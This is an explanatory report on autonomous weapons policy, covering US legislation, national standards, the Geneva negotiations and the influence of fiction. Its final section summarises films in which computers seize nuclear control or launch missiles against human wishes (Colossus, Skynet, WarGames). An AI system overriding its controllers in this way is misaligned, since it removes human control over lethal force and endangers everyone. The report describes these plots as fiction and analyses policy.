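Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to acquire and spread these weapons under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners aim to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and start initial operations by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The memo's mission statement mentions "persistent combat power"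 but not human judgment.

A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill that may not pass. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the annual defence bill as tenuous.

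Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like" authorities, which could include buying weapons. The directive applies to all combatant commands, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons properly, testing them and submitting them for review. Unless the rewritten directive adds the new command to that list, it may be unclear who has to submit a weapon that the command develops itself.

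### The House and Senate texts

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could put some of these rules into law. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These requirements would help investigators know whom to question after a wrongful strike, but they would not rule out any type of weapon.

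The Senate committee's version is much more detailed. It would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Taken alone, this would repeat the directive's undefined standard in a statute. Liang reports that the committee tried to give the standard more content by requiring that systems:

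- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or to end the use of force;
- have fail-safes that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would write the existing senior review into law and put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that systems work as expected. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also, however, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies.

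The Senate text's qualifiers determine how much it would exclude. The committee drew heavily on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's bill would require similar features "to the maximum extent practicable", but supervision, means to intervene and manual fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design". The army could therefore argue that supervision is not appropriate for the hypothetical infantry drone because it has no radio link. Without the qualifiers, the drone would be unlawful, and so would any loitering munition that its crew cannot recall.

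Kelly's bill is stricter about testing and reporting. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision, an independent team would have to try to jam and deceive it, and the test office would then have to certify it. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal, as in aviation safety. The military would also have to report when a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. These near misses matter because strikes on the wrong target may be too rare, or too poorly recorded, to reveal a software fault.

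Neither chamber's text has become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House vote in July was 216 to 212, and that a Senate motion to take up that chamber's version won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. If Congress does not pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Democratic-led committees start again. Jack Reed, a sponsor of the bill that supplied most of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so that bill's requirements could well return.

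### Britain and France

Britain's 2022 policy statement on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but this is hard to test without a definition of "fully autonomous". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

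JSP 936, a British defence directive from November 2024, explains how the armed forces should put their AI principles into practice. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI ethics and to assess the risks of their projects. It covers AI throughout defence, including the decision-support software that the American Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. Like that directive, it governs how officials approve a system and does not list forbidden weapons.

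France's position may be less strict than it first appears. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped human control. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee said France should renounce lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and attack without a human commander having assessed the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and attack targets within limits of time and space set by a commander. The invented infantry drone could fall into this category.

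### China, Russia and Israel

China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China seems to mean that a weapon must have all five. If so, adding an off switch would exempt a weapon from the ban, and because indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, the ban would add very little to existing law.

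China's definition of acceptable weapons is stricter and requires that people be able to suspend them at any time. The infantry drone isn't acceptable by these criteria because nobody can recall it, but it isn't unacceptable either because it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately by design. China has left this middle ground largely undefined.

Russia accepts the need for human control but maintains that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form control takes. In a 2019 working paper, it defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator. Because ordnance includes bombs and munitions, Russia could plausibly argue that this definition excludes single-use attack drones, such as the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

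Israel also opposes new rules specific to these weapons. It argued in 2020 that people will always operate them and that people, not the machines, apply the law. Like the United States, it prefers the term "human judgment". It does not seem to have published a detailed national policy comparable to Directive 3000.09.

### Which standards would permit the infantry drone?

None of the six standards clearly forbids a weapon that selects human targets by itself. The table applies each standard to the hypothetical drone, assuming it passes an ordinary legal review.

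| State | Main test | Would it permit the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, after senior review or a waiver |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Probably, if a commander sets its limits |
| France | No weapon that acts outside a commander's framework | Probably, within set limits |
| China | Not all five "unacceptable" characteristics | Not banned, but not clearly acceptable |
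| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Yes |
| Israel | Human judgment and existing law | Probably |

These are readings of public texts, and a military may follow stricter rules in secret or decide that such a drone is a bad idea. Approval under a national policy also does not make an attack lawful. If the ICRC is right that nobody can use such a weapon against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, the legal review should stop it in most cases, although the government that wants the weapon also carries out the review.

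### Are the standards too loose?

Critics complain that words such as "appropriate" let governments approve whatever they like. The Senate committee's text has a similar problem, since NOTUS found that it does not specify what human judgment would look like. Just Security argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition and that the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

The criticism is right about types of weapon, but the American directive does exclude weapons with certain faults. Officials who applied it honestly could not approve a drone that might wander outside its search area, a display that operators can't understand, or software that nobody has tested against deception. These faults are serious, and a vague promise of human control would not rule them out. But outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the rules. Congress receives yearly reports on approvals and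 deployments until the end of 2029, but the public has no comparable account of which weapons the reviewers refused, or why.

Defenders of flexible standards reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. The directive's history offers some support for this view. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed ships and vehicles, but not those that defended uncrewed ones. The Pentagon added that exemption in 2023, after drones and robotic boats had become much more common. If the exemptions had been set by statute, adding one would have required an act of Congress.

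They also fear that a strict rule, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, would ban useful defences like the supply ship's gun. Kelly's bill offers a way to avoid this, because it expressly protects weapons that intercept incoming threats and are designed for human supervision. An exception like that is not hard to write, so missile defence is a weak reason to reject all fixed rules.

Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A required error rate or a list of approved sensors might be obsolete in a year, but a duty to keep records or report near misses would make sense for almost any weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not depend on a particular technology either, though the case for it could weaken if machines could reliably recognise surrender. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after one or two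 years, which would force it to revisit them. But a divided Congress might fail to renew them, leaving the Pentagon's own policy as the only limit.

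## International law and the text under negotiation in Geneva

A government can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, but it needs other states' agreement to change a treaty. International humanitarian law (IHL) already binds every state that uses such weapons in war. In Geneva, states are negotiating what to add to that law and whether the additions should be binding.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

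Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when they study, develop, buy or adopt it. Russia, China, Britain and France have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and India have not, though US policy still requires legal reviews.

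Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. A single review before purchase also suits an artillery shell better than a drone whose software changes every month. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), therefore called for another review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

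Two governments can both carry out the review that Article 36 requires and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, because reviewers can only apply the law as their government understands it. Suppose tests show that a drone tells soldiers from civilians better than human pilots do, but nobody can supervise it after launch. A lawyer who thinks IHL requires human control over each attack has to reject the drone, while one who thinks IHL requires only that attacks be lawful may approve it.

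### Does existing law already require human control?

In the December text, the Group of Governmental Experts provisionally agreed that international humanitarian law places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Governments draw different conclusions from this. The ICRC and many supporters of a treaty reason that people can fulfil their duties only if they control the attack, so the law already implies some human control.

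Russia accepts the premise but thinks each state may decide what follows from it. Its delegate repeated this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 and said they saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The US delegation wanted to separate law from good practice. Its delegate asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark everything else as not law, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this approach, human control can be a sensible way to comply with IHL without being a separate duty, so an army that complies by other means breaks no rule.

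The December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance. Both sides of the disagreement could accept this sentence because "needed" can mean legally required or merely necessary in practice. States were more explicit in a 1907 convention, which bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Supporters of a treaty can cite this as a precedent for a rule on control, while opponents can reply that states wrote such a rule down when they wanted one.

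### The definition in the September report

The GGE adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work and 30 days of formal meetings under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group's mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument. The report is therefore non-binding material for a possible treaty.

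Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, without intervention by a person operating it. The December text described the combination as "functionally integrated" and did not include loss of life in the main definition. Under that text, a weapon still met the definition if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

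*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the new wording. Sari first objects to "operating together", which replaced functional integration. The earlier term suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same and avoids a term they had understood in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together in a much looser arrangement, and the parts involved may change from one attack to the next.

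A hypothetical coastal defence network links ten cameras, a computer and three missile launchers. The camera that finds a ship may differ from day to day. If the network can also use pictures from a harbour authority's traffic camera, that camera may be part of an autonomous weapon on some days but not on others, so lawyers reviewing the network could not list its components in advance.

Sari's second objection is that the word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to an autonomous attack, and a state might then have to review it under Article 36. He doesn't think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended this one. The objection seems weaker than the first because "capable" describes the combination, not each part. But the word is hard to apply without knowing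 which parts the combination includes.

The definition may also be too narrow. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a member of a South Korean peace group who attended the session, describes a dispute over whether to write "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan's delegate warned that under the first wording, people who matched a data profile, such as those wearing a uniform or carrying a weapon, might count as a specific group. A weapon that chose its victims from among them could then fall outside the definition. The ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh also wanted the second wording, but the final text has the first.

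The first wording is close to the Pentagon's test for semi-autonomous weapons. IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so OhmyNews goes too far in concluding that the result allows indiscriminate killing. A weapon outside the definition would be exempt only from the additional measures. A state that wanted to avoid those measures would have to argue that "anyone in khaki with a rifle" is a specific group.

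### What states cut

The December text prohibited three things:

1. Using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL.
2. Using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires.
3. Using them to attack civilians or civilian objects.

It also said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with a small exception for training and developing countermeasures. This provision was still in the July 2026 draft as paragraph 34, but the chair removed it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal.

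The ICRC's paper for the session uses the July numbering. The definition is still paragraph 25 in the adopted report. The chair's revision of 3 September deleted paragraph 34, so the requirement for human judgement and control moved from paragraph 36 to paragraph 35.

| Provision in the drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Restrict use to military objects | In the December text, gone by July |
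| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Not in the December text, added by July, then removed |
| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | In the December text, missing from the adopted report |
| No significant changes by the weapon to its own mission without human intervention | In the December text, missing from the adopted report |
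| New legal review after major modifications | In the December text, missing from the adopted report |

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It adds that the final text dropped references to design and development and narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. This leaves out human rights law, which matters most if police forces acquire these weapons. France listed the last two items in the table among the subjects that still needed work. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review modified weapons.

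Some of the cuts have a legal rationale. In den Bosch acknowledged that several delegations did not regard the terms in one disputed paragraph as agreed IHL terms. Presenting a term such as "explainability" as existing law could mislead the lawyers who have to apply the text. But the group could have kept the four requirements and labelled them as recommended practice. They were among the few parts of the draft that engineers could have turned into tests.

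### Control, then human judgement

The December text referred to "human judgement and control". In the final report this became "control and human judgment". According to OhmyNews, the United States led the push for the change, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted judgement to come first. Egypt's delegate objected that control means little without judgement, and that under the new word order a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine.

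The grammar supports Egypt's concern, because "human" now describes only the judgement. If the order were reversed, it could also describe the control. Software can exercise some forms of control, such as a geofence that stops a drone from leaving an area.

Ireland and Norway secured a sentence that partly closes this gap: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People must use that judgement to decide which measures will ensure compliance with IHL, and then carry them out. A geofence alone would therefore not be enough, because someone has to judge whether it makes the attack lawful.

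But the sentence requires judgement about the measures, not about each target. A commander who properly studies an area, then limits a drone to four square kilometres of it and half an hour, could satisfy the requirement without knowing whom the drone will kill. Italy's delegate said afterwards that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". This is close to the American standard of appropriate human judgment, and far from Article 36's original demand for a separate human judgement for each attack.

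The ICRC had also urged states to keep the July draft's detailed guidance on how to exercise control. Panama complained after the report's adoption that some such measures were missing.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. The first prohibits certain autonomous weapons, and the second allows the others under restrictions, such as limits on where and how long they operate. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol of this kind within a year.

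The two-tier structure is no longer very controversial. When Switzerland asked on 3 September whether the draft kept clear prohibitions alongside effective regulation, the US delegate answered that this point seemed well addressed. Governments disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. The September report's prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which no state may lawfully use, so they would not outlaw any weapon that is lawful now. Restating the ban could still help lawyers who review weapons decide what to ask about an autonomous one.

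The ICRC proposed two clauses that would go beyond existing law. One, in the first tier, would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words also appear in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Because the clause covers weapons "designed or used" this way, a state could not evade it by buying a drone designed to target vehicles and reprogramming it to target soldiers.

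The other clause, in the second tier, would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The table shows how both clauses would apply to hypothetical weapons that have passed an ordinary legal review.

| Target of the autonomous weapon | Under the September report's prohibitions | With the ICRC's clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles approaching a warship | Permitted | Permitted |
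| Tanks of one model | Permitted | Permitted |
| Civilian lorries that an army has taken over | Permitted if the user can limit the effects | Not permitted |
| People carrying rifles | Permitted if the user can limit the effects | Prohibited |

The third row shows the military disadvantage. An army that moves its ammunition in ordinary lorries would be safe from its enemy's autonomous weapons, but not from missiles or drones whose operators had chosen a particular lorry. The disadvantage would be greatest where jamming makes piloted drones useless. The ICRC thinks protecting civilians justifies it.

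### The vote in New York

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026), 163 states voted in favour and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The committee's vote is preliminary, and the full Assembly usually holds the formal vote in December.

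In December 2024 the full Assembly passed an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Support has since stayed about the same, but the United States and Israel have joined the opposition.

Not all of the 163 states that voted for the resolution support a binding treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so a government can vote for one and still resist a treaty. The ICRC described this resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could turn out to be non-binding. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations in Geneva, 70 of them full members of the CCW. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 states backed regulation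 in November.

### The Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. At the seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the CCW's 128 members had to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

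*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates cut back Schialer's plan. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates said outside closed meetings. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported the plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them, and others wanted an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol.

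On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the majority made repeated concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the text contained neither.

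States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the GGE will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the agreed word as "develop", apparently because it draws on a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

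The noun in the Geneva mandate may matter more than the disputed verb before it. In 2019, at Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate refers only to an instrument, so a government can take part for two years and then argue, without contradicting anything it agreed to, that the result should be a political declaration.

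Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference did not meet UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal that states conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

### Where governments stand

Russia was the main obstacle to a negotiating mandate. It wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises The Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

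The US position is less simple than Løvold's headline suggests. In September the American delegation asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and with legal and technical expert subgroups to clarify how IHL applies and which measures help states comply. But it pressed for the September cuts, voted against the UN resolution and would not commit to a binding treaty. A process that explains existing law without adding duties would suit the US well.

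China said in September that it supported continuously developing rules within the CCW, and Antena 3 lists it among the states willing to consider a new protocol in November. This position may commit China to little, since its own definition of an unacceptable weapon covers very few weapons.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the fastest timetable. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and political commitments. France said it could support negotiations, though it would also accept a weaker mandate. The Antena 3 article first reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but then lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed binding rules. Perhaps these three governments were willing to discuss a protocol but preferred a non-binding text.

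India supported further discussion but warned against stigmatising new technology. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate. Both countries, along with South Korea, opposed moving the subject to another forum, because a treaty without the main military powers might have little effect on the weapons those powers build.

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 members that Human Rights Watch counted are more than half of the convention's 128 members, so they could probably force such a conference to meet. The conference would still need consensus to adopt a protocol, because Article 8 requires the same procedure that states used to adopt the CCW itself. A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

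## How fiction has shaped ideas of what machines should not decide

Diplomats in Geneva negotiate over "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but newspapers and campaigners usually call them killer robots. The word "robot" comes from a play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), in which governments arm artificial workers as soldiers and the workers later wipe out humanity. It is common to hear that people want humans to control killing because they have absorbed stories like this. That could mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

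1. Fiction supplies the vocabulary. It is enough to find people using a story's words or images after the story appeared.
2. Fiction changes opinions. This needs an experiment in which chance determines who sees the fiction or is thinking about it, because people who like science fiction may differ from others in many ways.
3. Fiction changes what officials and developers do. This needs documents or testimony that link a story to a decision, and some reason to think that the decision would otherwise have been different.

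### Asimov's first law and a weapon that works

Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The first forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first.

Most weapons break Asimov's first law when they work as intended, because armies use them to injure people or to destroy things with people inside. The law makes no exception for enemy soldiers or for human approval, so it would forbid a robot to fire at people whether its operator gave the command or the robot picked the target itself. It therefore restricts harm regardless of who decides to cause it, and is far stricter than anything the ICRC has proposed. A gun that shoots down uncrewed missiles could comply with the law, and the clause about inaction might even require a robot to fire it.

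Asimov also described how people would get round the law. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers on a government project remove the clause about inaction from some robots because robots keep dragging staff away from mild radiation. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a roboticist plans warships with robot brains that would attack other ships, believing that nobody is aboard. The Pentagon's exemptions for weapons that attack only equipment raise a similar problem.

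### Four films about strategic decisions

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a "doomsday machine" that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. Nobody can switch it off, so the threat holds even if a leader would hesitate to retaliate. A deranged American general starts the disaster by ordering his bombers to attack, and the machine then does what its builders designed it to do. Its real Soviet counterpart, Perimeter, went on duty two decades later and kept a human crew.

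In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US president gives a computer control of the nuclear arsenal because it feels no fear or anger. Its builders seal it inside a mountain to protect it from tampering, so they cannot turn it off either. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and enforces peace by firing missiles when people disobey, which by its own standard fulfills its task of preventing war.

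*WarGames* (1983) opens with a test in which more than a fifth of US missile crews fail to launch when ordered to. Officials replace them with a computer. A teenager dials into it, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated war. Officers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, mistake the simulation for a Soviet attack and nearly retaliate. The computer then tries to launch the missiles itself, but stops when it concludes that nuclear war has no winner ("The only winning move is not to play", as quoted in The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*).

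In *The Terminator* (1984), a US defence network called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It later sends a machine back in time to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. The machine knows only her name and her city, so it works through the telephone book and kills two other Sarah Connors before it finds her. Those two deaths come from a target profile that fits the wrong people, which is a more ordinary fault than the rebellion people remember.

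The characters who hand these decisions to machines have reasons that real strategists also give. They want a threat the enemy will believe, a decision-maker who stays calm, or certainty that someone will carry out the order. At least one senior officer took the opposite view. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that General James Hartinger of NORAD loved the message the writers were already putting in the film, that humans should stay in the loop. Lasker says Hartinger complained about pressure from the Defense Department to take humans out so that things could move faster. If Lasker remembers correctly, people in the military already disagreed about the danger the film warned of.

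### Who brings up the Terminator

The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter's earlier article, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), describes how the campaign began. Journalists were using *Terminator* references for military robots by 2007. When worried scientists asked disarmament groups for help, the groups turned them down, partly because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. The groups did not launch the campaign until 2013. One veteran campaigner explained that they took the name "killer robots" because it was better to adopt an insult and use it as protection.

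At the May 2014 Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention the Terminator or RoboCop on the floor. The speakers who mentioned them wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and then promised an "objective" view.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons seem to have avoided the language of science fiction with diplomats while using it to reach everyone else. The bibliography of Carpenter's 2016 study lists two pieces that the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published in 2014: "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" and "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". A 2016 article in The Conversation, republished by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, also described the weapons as moving from science fiction to reality.

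Soldiers and manufacturers also refer to *The Terminator*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" over whether to field machines that decide to kill. The Ukrainian company that described the test near Bakhmut called its autonomous setting "Terminator" mode. Using vocabulary from fiction does not commit anyone to a position, since people have used the same film to warn against these weapons, to mock that warning and to name a product.

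### Do films change opinions?

According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave think that audiences don't neatly keep a story's facts and discard its fiction. In their theory, the story leaves a "synthetic experience" that mixes with real knowledge and affects how people behave in politics.

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested whether this happens with autonomous weapons, in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinion. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer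 robots".

Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted viewers.

The first result is good evidence against a large effect of campaign language, but it does not rule out a small one. With about 500 people in each half, a true difference of five percentage points would usually go undetected. The result for devoted viewers is harder to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned who got the reminder, but not who had watched the films, and people who already distrust technology may enjoy stories in which it goes wrong. In 2014 Carpenter reported, probably from the same survey, that having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference. The effect on devoted viewers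 may therefore have appeared only when the researchers examined a subgroup, and such findings often fail to replicate.

Most opponents, when asked, gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and accountability, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans' fear comes more from the weapons themselves than from films. That seems likely, though under Daniel and Musgrave's theory, people would not know which of their beliefs came from stories. If decades of films have affected nearly everyone, including people who never saw *The Terminator*, one more reminder in a survey would change little. Testing that would require people who had grown up without such films.

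### "WarGames" at the White House

The best-documented influence of fiction on policy began at Camp David on 4 June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* the day after its release. Four days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist who drew on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, Vessey returned a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

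The film's influence on NSDD-145 is less clear than the sequence of events. NSDD-145 replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A CIA cover note of 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite the older directive. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question. Adding computers, which the note describes as a significant change of scope, is what one would expect if the film had influenced the rewrite. But the note does not mention the film, and the change could also have been prompted by newspaper reports that same August that teenagers in Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

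Experts had warned of the problem even earlier. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who also advised the writers of *WarGames*, had told the Defense Department for years that outsiders could get into its computers. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, points out that the warning finally reached the department through a president who had seen the film. This suggests a modest and believable influence, in which Reagan's question made senior officials deal with a problem they had neglected, though experts already knew about it.

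Bankston adds that members of Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking and treated it as realistic. Congress later cut back the powers over civilian computers that NSDD-145 had given the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service.

The directive addresses only half of the film's plot. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) requires agencies to secure computers that handle classified information, creates a steering group and gives the director of the National Security Agency a central role. It focuses at first on computers connected to telecommunications networks, like the one the boy in the film breaks into. It does not cover who may order a nuclear launch or the replacement of missile crews with software.

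The published text omits one secret paragraph, which probably isn't about launch authority either. The paragraph in the same place in an undated White House draft deals with foreign purchases and leases of property that might threaten US communications.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, told MEL Magazine that the film's true legacy was to put more humans in the loop. He cites no order or change in procedure, and NSDD-145, the 1984 presidential directive on computer security, does not support his claim.

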